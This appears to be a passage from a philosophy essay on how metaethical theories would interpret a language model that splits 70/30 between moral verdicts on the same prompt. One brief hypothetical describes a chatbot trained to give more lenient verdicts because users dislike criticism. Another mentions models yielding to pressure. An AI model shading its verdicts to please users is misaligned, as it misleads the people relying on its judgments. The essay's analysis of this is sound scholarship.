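T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a more specific procedure. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A judge applying this to the employee compares the objections people could make to different principles. A principle allowing such silences burdens colleagues who would want to know about their mistakes, while one forbidding such silences burdens everyone who would have to report trivial slips. If the colleagues' objection is stronger, her silence was wrong.

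An answer that discusses honesty but not the burden of reporting slips contains only half of this comparison, as does an answer that discusses only tact. If the 70 and the 30 divide along those lines, the reasoning in both groups was incomplete, and anyone can confirm this by reading the answers.

The answers could also all cover both sides and differ only in how much weight they give each. A legal expert found this pattern in the conflicting court opinions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected from models. Then no run has skipped an objection, but the reasoning may still be unfinished, because giving one objection more weight requires a reason.

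The prompt may also lack a relevant fact. Scanlon allows that there might be several principles for the same activity that no one could reasonably reject. If a community has settled on one of them, it is generally wrong to ignore it for one's own convenience. For example, some workplaces expect people to point out every slip in a document, while others leave that to whoever wrote it. If the right verdict depends on which kind of workplace this is, a good response would be to ask, and more runs of the same prompt cannot supply that information.

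If the procedure finds that either choice was permissible, then her silence was not wrong, and only one verdict is correct. Both verdicts remain open only if a principle that forbids the silence and a principle that permits it survive the procedure equally well, and nothing about her workplace determines which one applies.

Scanlon is a constructivist about wrongness but not about reasons, which he thinks people discover. His view fits what *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on the philosopher Sharon Street, calls restricted constructivism. Such views explain why some normative judgments are correct by appealing to others that are already correct. The realist's problem can therefore return for the judgments they appeal to. If two runs disagree about the strength of the colleague's objection, and that strength is not constructed, at least one run is wrong.

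### Whose standpoint decides

Street extends constructivism to reasons themselves. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) defines constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be good, required or worth doing. She rejects the usual definition in terms of a procedure. On her definition of a reason, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

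On this view, whether the employee had a reason to speak up depends on her values, not the model's. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that judging that someone else has a reason to act doesn't give them that reason. Even 100 unanimous verdicts could not make her silence wrong. The model can only work out, well or badly, what her commitments imply.

Two employees who send the same prompt may also have different commitments. One may value candor above almost everything, while the other regards unrequested corrections as an insult. If wrongness depends on each person's reasons, "wrong" could be the correct answer for one and "not wrong" for the other. But the prompt doesn't mention either employee's commitments, so each would get the answer that is correct for her only by luck.

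The model may have something like a standpoint, which its verdicts express. Whether 100 runs share a standpoint depends on whether the judge is the weights, the conversation or the service. If it is the weights, a single standpoint contains the conflicting verdicts. According to *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Street holds that if someone makes two directly conflicting judgments in full awareness, neither is a genuine judgment. This rule doesn't apply to the runs, because no run has access to the others' verdicts and so the condition of full awareness isn't met.

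Her treatment of conflicts that people haven't noticed is a better fit. *Applications in Metaethics* gives the example of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street argues that the more deeply held judgment takes priority, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds the judgment and how central it is to her whole web of normative judgments. Her judgment about living a long, healthy life is deeper, so she should leave the chili.

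How often a verdict comes up doesn't measure its depth in this sense. "Wrong" might come up in 70 runs because the prompt lists it first, while "not wrong" fits better with the model's stable verdicts about tact and trivial errors. To find out which verdict is more central, a researcher would have to count, for each one, how many of the model's stable verdicts on related cases would need to change if the model accepted it.

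The handout also objects that the rule about depth relies on a substantive moral intuition, which Street says her theory avoids. She replies that the question concerns one particular agent's reasons, and that we should identify an agent with her strongest and most central values. This reply is weaker for a model, because it is unclear which agent the question is about.

The rule also doesn't help when neither judgment is deeply held. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes someone who judges both that she ought to have soup instead of salad and that she ought to have salad instead of soup. On Street's view, neither judgment counts, so neither can give her a reason. But both dishes are nice and filling, so she surely has some reason to order each.

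A constructivist might try to derive those reasons from her further judgment that she ought to have lunch. Street's principle is that someone who ought to pursue an end has a reason to take the necessary means to it. But soup is a sufficient means to lunch, not a necessary one, since salad would also do. If the principle covered every sufficient means, a person who ought to relieve her hunger would have a reason to kill herself, because that would end the hunger too. The paper considers several repairs and concludes that none works.

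The employee's case is an everyday one, and perhaps neither judgment is deep. Suppose she herself knowingly judged both that she ought to speak up and that she ought to stay silent. If the two judgments canceled out and none of her other values bore on the case, she would have had no reason to speak, so her silence would not have been wrong. A constructivist can avoid this odd result, in which her confusion excuses her, by treating the conflict as reasoning she still has to finish.

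### Copies that act on opposite verdicts

Korsgaard holds that reasons come from acts of will, and that an act must belong to the agent as a whole. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that to act, a person has to bring her competing impulses under a principle she is prepared to follow in similar cases. Without one, there would be only a series of impulses and nobody who acts on them. In earlier work, she argues that people need this unity for a practical reason, since each has only one body to act with.

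Copies of a model don't share a body, so two copies advising different employees can act on opposite verdicts without interfering with each other, as two human consultants could. Because nothing forces the copies to agree, it is natural on Korsgaard's account to treat them as several agents rather than one agent that has failed to unify itself.

Copies that share a task are different. Suppose a company uses several copies of a model to manage one inbox. One copy judges that keeping quiet about the mistake would be wrong and drafts a message to the colleague. Another judges that silence is fine and deletes the draft, and the first writes it again. Together they neither tell the colleague nor decide to stay silent. If the company presents the system as a single assistant, that assistant has failed in the way Korsgaard describes.

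Having one body doesn't guarantee that an agent is unified. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, discusses a version that Street considers, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the agonizing operation he scheduled for that day. In effect, his earlier selves work against his Tuesday self, deliberately making sure that it suffers. Copies of a model that had to consult a shared record of past decisions could be more unified than he is.

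Some philosophers doubt that unity deserves so much weight. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. The employee might reasonably want both to be frank and to spare her colleague's feelings, and never fully resolve the conflict. But she can still act on one desire while having both, whereas the copies in the inbox undo each other's work.

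### Asking a model to reconcile its verdicts

A researcher could test which diagnosis fits by showing the model its own conflicting answers. Rawls describes something similar in people, who often blame someone for a trait he couldn't have changed even if he had chosen to. When shown that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they frequently decide on reflection that their judgment was mistaken.

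For the employee's case, the researcher would take one of the 70 "wrong" answers and one of the 30 "not wrong" answers, each with its reasons, and put both into a new conversation. She would tell the model where the answers came from and ask it to explain the conflict and give a verdict. The model could also reply that the case is open or that it needs another fact. She would repeat this with 100 pairs, alternating which answer comes first, and then run another round with pairs of the resulting answers that still conflict.

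| Result over many repetitions | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|
| One verdict prevails, and the model identifies a checkable error in the other answer | Bad execution |
| One verdict prevails after the model combines considerations that each answer had left out, or most runs ask for the same missing fact | Unfinished reasoning |
| Most runs conclude, for similar reasons, that neither verdict can be ruled out | Both verdicts open |
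| The verdicts still split | None yet |

The size of the remaining split would also help a constructivist assess the verdicts. If 95 of the 100 reconciled answers gave the same verdict, pairwise disagreement would fall from 0.42 to about 0.10. If the model ignored the earlier answers, disagreement would stay at about 0.42. If the model always gave the verdict it read first, alternating the order would produce an even split, and disagreement would rise to 0.5.

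The test needs a control, because a model that tends to give way under pressure might find merit in any two opposing answers. The researcher could pair a nearly unanimous verdict, for example that a driver should stop for a pedestrian, with an invented argument against it. If the model also called that case open, its conclusion about the employee would mean little.

Nobody seems to have published this test on a model's own conflicting moral verdicts. Liao and colleagues came close when they trained a judge model to make its overall and separate verdicts agree, but that training did not show which verdict the model should give up. Further reflection also may not produce agreement, since it did not reduce the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in people.

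Even if the model settled on one verdict, a realist could say that the verdict was mistaken. A constructivist has less reason to worry about this but can't dismiss it, because the verdict counts only if the procedure that produced it was suitable. A model might converge on "wrong" only because it was trained to put honesty first in every case.

### Why a majority may not have a coherent view

A simpler proposal is to take the model's majority verdict on each question and call the whole set its standpoint. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* why this can fail. Suppose the employee said "sure, probably" when her colleague asked her to check a report, and he delivered it a week late. The model has to decide whether she made a promise, whether a promise like that would still bind her after the delay, and whether she must now check the report. She must check it if and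 only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes.

| | She made a promise | Such a promise still binds | She must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Run 2 | yes | no | no |
| Run 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each run is consistent, but most runs accept that she made a promise, most accept that it still binds her, and most deny that she must keep it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, where most judges can find that there was a valid contract and most can find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

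For Street, such a set of majority verdicts is useless as a standpoint, because it implies both that the employee must check the report and that she need not. The distribution itself, which shows that one run in three accepted all three claims, does not contain this contradiction. The contradiction appears only when someone reduces each column to its majority verdict.

A developer can't solve the problem in general by switching to another voting rule. List and Pettit prove that every rule violates at least one of these conditions: it accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, it treats all individuals alike, it treats all propositions alike, and it always produces a collective view that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

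One option is to vote only on whether the employee made a promise and whether it binds her, and to deduce the rest. The system would then tell her that she must check the report, although the verdict in two of the three runs was that she need not. This option also requires deciding which questions to treat as premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone who is sure that she need not check the report could infer that she never made a promise.

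Another option is to let one individual decide everything. A chatbot already does something like this when it gives each user the answer from a single run. That run may be an unlucky draw, but if its verdicts are consistent, so is the advice. A single run can therefore be more consistent than the majority verdicts of many runs.

A developer could also require more than a simple majority. With k connected questions, accepting only answers given in more than (k − 1)/k of the runs guarantees a consistent set. For three questions, the threshold is two thirds. Fewer than a third of the runs can then differ from each accepted answer, so fewer than all of them can differ from any of the three. At least one run must therefore contain every accepted answer, and since that run is consistent, the set is too. A 70% majority is enough for three connected questions but not for four, where the threshold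 is 75%. This rule leaves some questions unanswered. In the promise case, no answer appears in more than two thirds of the runs, so the system would have no view on any of the questions.

### When a procedure calls for chance

Some good procedures include a random draw. If several people have equally strong claims to something they can't share, Rawls recommends an "impartially arbitrary" method, such as seeing who draws the highest card. The method is arbitrary because a high card has nothing to do with the strength of anyone's claim, and impartial because everyone had the same chance beforehand.

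John Broome explains in *Fairness* (1990) why such a lottery is fair. He thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When only one person can have the good, an equal chance of getting it gives the others a partial substitute. But if two patients have equal claims to a kidney, they should have equal chances of getting it, so a model that chooses one of them in 70 of 100 runs and the other in 30 is not holding a fair lottery.

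In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use chance to handle doubt about which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates can bargain before they vote, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Under majority rule, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Proportional chances give the minority something to bargain with. The 70/30 model resembles the final draw without the bargaining, and its shares may not reflect anyone's credences.

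Creel and Hellman (2022) offer a third argument for chance in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which discusses automated decisions about jobs and loans. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not necessarily a moral problem on its own, but becomes a serious one when many firms rely on the same algorithm and it shuts the same people out everywhere. Randomness can reduce that harm. If ten employers use a model that always rejects a particular applicant, she gets no offers. If each employer's run independently had a 30% chance of accepting her, she would have a 97% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

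The objection to extending these arguments to moral verdicts is that a lottery can decide who receives a good, or what to do, but not which moral claim to assert. Unlike people, the verdicts "wrong" and "not wrong" are not owed fair treatment. Someone who loses a kidney lottery can also be told honestly why she lost. But an employee who reads that her silence was wrong will assume that the reasons in the answer decided the verdict, when a random draw may have done so.

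A defender of chance can reply that giving advice is also an act. An adviser whose reasoning leaves two verdicts open still has to say something, and could choose between them at random. Also, if a chatbot gave millions of people only the verdict it reaches in 70% of runs, none of them would hear the other view from it. This resembles Creel and Hellman's worry about one algorithm making everyone's decisions.

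This reply works for recommendations. The model could tell the employee that she may speak up or stay silent, and offer to pick for her. But the reply doesn't justify an unqualified verdict, because Rawls allows a lottery only when equal claims can't all be satisfied even in part. A kidney can't be divided, but an answer can include both views and the reasons for each, unless the prompt allows only a single label.

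## How an expressivist would assess a distribution of verdicts

An expressivist who looks at the 100 answers about the employee's silence has to ask which attitude, if any, they express. When a friend says "wrong" on Monday and "not wrong" on Friday, we would naturally think she disapproved on Monday and had stopped by Friday. The model's answers are harder to interpret. The model might have a single moderate attitude, such as mild disapproval, that produces "wrong" in 70 runs and "not wrong" in 30. The attitude might instead vary between runs, with disapproval present in 70 and absent in 30. Or the answers might read like verdicts without expressing any attitude.

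Whether language models have attitudes is unsettled. A 70/30 split in the 100 answers is compatible with all of these possibilities, so researchers would have to look at what else the model does.

### Looking for an attitude behind the verdicts

A single mild attitude should affect the model's actions as well as its verdicts. If the model manages the employee's inbox, it should draft a note to the colleague when that takes one line, but perhaps not when it means disturbing him on holiday. As with a split caused by vagueness, the share of "wrong" verdicts should also rise steadily with the damage the mistake does, whichever order the labels appear in.

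If the runs differ in attitude, a run that answered "wrong" should later judge similar cases of staying silent more harshly than a run that answered "not wrong". This test needs a control, because language models tend to stay consistent with what is already in the conversation. A researcher could insert "not wrong" as if the model had said it and check whether the model defends that verdict just as readily. If it does, the later leniency comes from the text in the conversation and is not evidence of an earlier attitude.

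It also matters whether the model gives its verdict before or after its reasons. All the runs use the same weights and prompt, so apart from rounding, the model's calculations are identical until the software makes its first random pick. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, nothing in the model distinguishes the 70 runs from the 30 until the verdict is out, so any difference in attitude would have to arise after the word that supposedly expresses it. When the reasons come first, the runs can diverge earlier, and the model could form one attitude in a frank run and another in a tactful run before reaching a verdict.

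The case that the verdicts express no attitude is strongest if they have no connection with the rest of the model's behavior, for instance if it drafts the same note to the colleague whichever verdict it has just given. Similarly, an actor who says "you were wrong" on stage doesn't thereby disapprove of anyone. But finding a connection wouldn't end the dispute, because some expressivists could count a disposition to blame and advise as an attitude, while others would require feelings, which behavior alone can't confirm.

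The link between verdict and attitude is disputed even for people. *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* argues against expressivism by comparing this link with the link between ordinary assertions and beliefs. Saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd. If saying "her silence was wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" is less absurd, then sincere moral assertions may not express disapproval the way ordinary assertions express belief.

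A verdict that expresses no attitude can still have some of the effects of one that does. The expressivist Simon Blackburn says in an interview that moralizing is basically a matter of expressing attitudes and putting pressure on plans, intentions and conduct (Blackburn (2002), in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*). The employee who reads "wrong" on her screen feels that pressure whether or not the verdict expresses disapproval.

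### What a 70/30 split could measure

Calling the model's attitude "middling" doesn't specify which feature of it is middling. Smith (2004), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (first published in 2002), notes that people can be more or less confident in their judgments about what is worth doing. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out the three features that Smith distinguishes. Certitude is how confident someone is in a judgment, robustness is how stable that confidence is as new information comes in, and importance is how good or bad she takes the thing judged to be. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, gives the example of someone who is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but thinks torture is much worse.

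Smith uses these features against non-cognitivism, the family of views, including most forms of expressivism, on which moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. A belief that lying is wrong can be more or less confident (certitude), can represent lying as more or less wrong (importance), and can be more or less stable in its confidence (robustness). A desire that people not lie seems to vary only in its strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability can correspond to robustness, but strength would have to correspond to both certitude and importance. Strength therefore can't distinguish someone who is sure that the silence was slightly wrong from someone who suspects that it was very wrong.

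Robustness is how stable the verdicts are when new information is added. The 70/30 split does not measure it, because all 100 runs have the same information. A researcher would have to add facts, such as that the colleague had a stressful week, and see how the split changes. If two models both start at 70/30, and one moves to 68/32 while the other moves to 20/80, the second is much less robust even though their original splits were identical.

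Certitude is a better candidate, since it belongs to a single moment. But changing the temperature changes the split without changing the model's confidence. This is also a problem for a realist who wants to interpret the share as a calibrated credence. At most, the split at a fixed temperature is a clue to certitude, and other evidence would have to support it.

The split could even arise because the wrong is minor. Suppose the model represents the silence in every run as trivially wrong, one on a ten-point scale. If it can answer only "wrong" or "not wrong", it might round up in 70 runs and down in 30. The split would then look like doubt, even though the model was confident that the silence was slightly wrong. Asking the model separately how serious the silence was and how sure it is could help distinguish doubt from low seriousness, though its stated confidence might also be inaccurate.

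### Whether attitudes have enough structure

Expressivists have tried to answer Smith by finding more structure in moral judgments, and Lenman does this by adding a belief. On one of his proposals, to judge that he ought to do something is to want to do it because he thinks an improved version of himself, perhaps cleverer and better informed, would want him to. Certitude is his confidence about what this improved self would want, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. In his example, he is quite sure that Improved Lenman would like him to quit smoking, but he has no idea whether Improved Lenman thinks it is time he got married.

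Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, makes a similar proposal using an ideal advisor, but also raises an objection to it. The speaker's own attitudes determine what counts as ideal, and the added belief about the advisor can't explain how confident she is in those attitudes. Ridge replies that common sense may not recognize this further kind of confidence. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, still consider confidence about fundamental moral questions a serious problem for non-cognitivists. The problem could matter for the employee's case, because if the runs differ over how much honesty matters in itself, a prediction about what a better-informed advisor would say may not explain the doubt.

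In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) instead uses two attitudes, one directed at the other, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Schroeder introduced it to explain why "wrong" and "not wrong" conflict. If "wrong" expressed disapproval and "not wrong" expressed tolerance, an expressivist would still have to explain why a person can't consistently have both. Schroeder's answer is that someone who thinks murder wrong is for blaming people for it, while someone who thinks it not wrong is for not blaming them, and blaming is plainly inconsistent with not blaming. On this account, 70 of the model's verdicts express being for blaming the employee, and 30 express being for not blaming her.

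Sepielli identifies certitude with how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance with how severe the blame is. In an example from Bykvist and Olson's *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (2012), someone who is highly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it weakly. Someone who is not very confident that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major wrong is weakly for blaming it strongly. According to Makins, Julia Staffel's 2019 reply to Smith builds on the same pair of attitudes.

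Bykvist and Olson object that how much someone is for something can change while their certitude stays the same. A person who becomes depressed may be less for praising charity work but just as sure that it is right. If a demon threatened her family unless she was for praising something, she would have an excellent reason to be for praising it but no reason to think it right. Similarly, a company might train its chatbot to blame people less because users dislike criticism. The chatbot would then answer "not wrong" more often because that pleases users, with no change in how sure it was about the silence.

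Bykvist and Olson also object that confidence has a natural maximum, complete certainty, but desire doesn't, because it is always possible to want something more. Sepielli sets the maximum by saying that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming". Bykvist and Olson find this absurd because, by the same reasoning, someone who is strongly but not fully for being happy would have to be more for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy.

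Like desires, the raw scores behind a model's verdict distribution have no natural maximum, and converting them into shares that add up to 100% doesn't supply one. Even if "wrong" had a 100% share, the model's disapproval, if it has any, could still be mild.

Makins thinks even simple desires have the structure Smith says they lack. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on one scale from negative to positive, until K. J. Kaplan proposed in 1972 that they measure the two sides separately. Someone with no feelings either way and someone with strong feelings both ways may both score in the middle of a single scale, but two scales distinguish the first person, who is indifferent, from the second, who is ambivalent. Makins argues that ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn during the Second World War between joining the Free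 French Forces and staying with his mother.

Like the single scale, a verdict distribution doesn't show how strong the support for each side is. Scores of 10.85 for "wrong" and 10 for "not wrong" give a 70/30 split at a temperature of 1, and so do scores of 0.85 and 0, because the split depends only on the gap between the scores. Raw scores don't measure the strength of moral reasons, but the example shows why a researcher would have to ask separately about the case for speaking up and the case for silence. The answers would help distinguish conflict, where both cases have strong support, from indifference, where both have weak support.

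One difficulty for Makins is that ambivalence increases with the strength of the competing reasons as well as with how evenly they balance. A person can be just as unsure whether a tiny fib was wrong as whether to leave her mother to go to war, yet be barely ambivalent about the fib. Makins accepts that ambivalence and strength are partly connected, and thinks certitude and importance are too. Other philosophers take the problem as a reason to give up non-cognitivism. Wolfgang Schwarz suspects that people have beliefs about moral questions, with ordinary degrees of confidence.

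### Plans, indifference and indecision

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), the philosopher Allan Gibbard treats judgments about what to do as plans. To think that the employee ought to have spoken up is to plan to speak up if in exactly her situation, even if one will never be in it. Nobody has plans for everything, so Gibbard describes a person's state of mind using the complete states it could develop into. Morton explains in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that these "hyperstates" are consistent extensions of the person's present state of mind, with a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency.

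A complete plan for what to do on noticing a colleague's harmless mistake can require speaking up, require silence or allow either. If calling silence "wrong" simply means ruling it out, a person's view of silence depends on which of these plans she still leaves open.

| State of mind | Complete plans still open | Verdict on the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks silence wrong | speaking up required | wrong |
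| Thinks silence not wrong | silence required, or either allowed | not wrong |
| Indifferent | either allowed | not wrong |
| Undecided | all three | none yet |

Indifference is a settled view, whereas an undecided model has no verdict to give. A model that was indifferent between speaking up and staying silent should answer "not wrong" in every run, so a 70/30 split is not a sign of indifference. Expressivists who start from preferences, as Silk does in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, can draw the same distinction. Someone who is indifferent likes each option at least as much as the other, while someone who is undecided may not have compared them.

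Plans can conflict even though they don't describe anything. A plan that rules out silence in the employee's situation is incompatible with one that allows it, because no complete plan does both. Gibbard calls this disagreement in plan. So for an expressivist, the 2,100 pairs of opposite answers still conflict if the answers express plans. If there is no attitude behind the text, the conflict is between the plans people would express by sincerely saying the same things.

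A distribution of verdicts can naturally represent indecision. Suppose the model leaves all three plans open and each run selects one at random, with a 70% chance of the plan that requires speaking up, a 10% chance of the plan that requires silence, and a 20% chance of the plan that allows either. The verdicts will then split 70/30 between calling her silence unacceptable and calling it acceptable. Each verdict is one that someone who had decided would give, but the model has not decided. The accurate answer would be that it has not settled whether her silence was acceptable. "Either choice is fine" would also be misleading, because that is the view of someone who has decided to allow both.

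Gibbard's picture doesn't capture the percentages, because the set of open plans is the same whether the runs split 70/30 or 50/50. Bykvist and Olson doubt that plans come in degrees. A plan can be more or less likely to survive a change of mind, but they point out that these are degrees of robustness, not of the plan itself. An expressivist could accept this and treat the 70% as a fact about how the software selects answers. The model would then be undecided, and it would not lean toward disapproval to any particular degree.

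An undecided judge can still have firm commitments. Under the principle Morton discusses, a person is committed to whatever holds in every complete state that her present state leaves open. If all the remaining plans require telling the colleague about a mistake that will cost a client money, the model is committed to telling in that case, even while it is undecided about the harmless mistake. A researcher could check for this pattern by looking for near-unanimous verdicts on closely related cases. If those verdicts vary too, indecision about one question is a less convincing explanation of the variability.

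### How an expressivist can call the variation a defect

Plans are useful partly because they settle matters in advance and let people rely on one another. Suppose the employee and her colleague separately ask the model whether to point out each other's harmless slips. They could work together well under either rule, but 42% of the time they will get opposite rules, and one of them will start offering corrections that the other considers intrusive. An expressivist can criticize the model for this without deciding which rule is better. This criticism is weaker for strangers at different firms, who have less to coordinate, and it would not apply to a model that gave everyone the same cruel advice.

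Flat verdicts also mislead the people who read them. When a friend sincerely calls something wrong, her listener learns how she is likely to react next time. An employee who reads "wrong" will assume that the model would disapprove if a coworker did the same thing tomorrow, but there is a 30% chance that it would say otherwise. If the model has no attitudes, she is also wrong to think that it disapproves at all. A disclaimer could correct that second mistake, but it wouldn't tell her that the verdict might easily have been different.

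Blackburn's work suggests a criticism that applies even if nobody relies on the answer. He describes a moral sensibility as something that takes in beliefs about the facts and produces attitudes. People have attitudes toward sensibilities as well as acts. They may admire one that takes in more facts or considers more people's interests, and disapprove of one that changes its output when somebody reorders two labels. According to Lenman, Blackburn explains doubt about whether an act is wrong as wondering what attitude one would have toward it after improving in various ways. On this account, calling a change an improvement expresses a desire about what sort of person to be.

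A judge that disapproves of deciding moral questions at random is defective by its own standards if it decides them that way. To test whether a model disapproves, a researcher could ask it whether a good adviser would give two people opposite verdicts on the same facts. The researcher would need to check the answer in the same ways as the model's other verdicts, including by asking the question 100 times, because the answer might vary too.

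An expressivist can also assess the split by asking whether it persists as the model improves. Suppose a developer removes the effect of label order and makes the model consider both honesty and tact before it answers. If the model then says "wrong" in 98 runs out of 100, an expressivist who endorses those changes can dismiss the 30 earlier "not wrong" answers as products of a worse sensibility. If the split stays at 70/30 after every change she regards as an improvement, the model's indecision may be reasonable, and the remaining fault is that it gives unqualified verdicts.

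### A judge that is content to vary

A model might have no higher-order attitude against varying its verdicts. Suppose every run produces the answer that there is nothing wrong with giving different people different verdicts on the same facts. An expressivist might then seem to have no grounds for complaint, because the model has no attitude against its own behavior.

But someone who calls the variation a fault is expressing her own attitude, not the model's. An expressivist can disapprove of a careless judge that is happy to be careless, just as she can criticize a cruel man who is happy to be cruel. She can also give reasons that don't depend on whether the model is content, for example that the two colleagues end up with opposite rules.

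Some expressivists can say more than this. Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism because it starts from attitudes but tries to justify talking as if there were moral truths. If calling a verdict true is just a way of endorsing it, a quasi-realist who accepts that the silence either was or was not wrong can agree with a realist that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts are false. The model's contentment doesn't change that count. Not every non-cognitivist can give this reply. On the version Makins defends, moral sentences are neither true nor false, so there are no false verdicts to count, only conflicting attitudes.

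The model could in turn disapprove of people who insist on one verdict for everyone. The critic might reply that the model would abandon this attitude if its sensibility improved, but she is using her own standards of improvement. The philosopher Andy Egan has raised a similar objection to quasi-realism. If being mistaken means having an attitude that wouldn't survive improvement, then someone whose attitude would survive every change she counts as an improvement seems unable to be wrong about it, although other people can be. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) discusses this as a charge of smugness and argues that an expressivist can limit its force by considering what is bad about smugness.

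Blackburn replies that what a person could recognize as an improvement may differ from what really is one. A critic who accepts this can condemn the model's indifference to consistency and still admit that her own attachment to consistency might be a flaw she can't see. Beddor holds in *Fallibility for Expressivists* that such an admission expresses moral uncertainty. Explaining it therefore requires the account of certitude that Smith says non-cognitivists lack, so a weakness in that account also weakens this defense against smugness.

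Blackburn takes moral judgments to express stable concerns rather than passing impulses, which also limits how much a judge can be content to vary and still be making moral judgments. If the model's verdicts changed at random on every question, including whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, it would have no stable concerns to express. The 70/30 model isn't like that if it is steady on most other cases. It could be content to have no settled view about the employee's silence, but then it should say so in all 100 runs.
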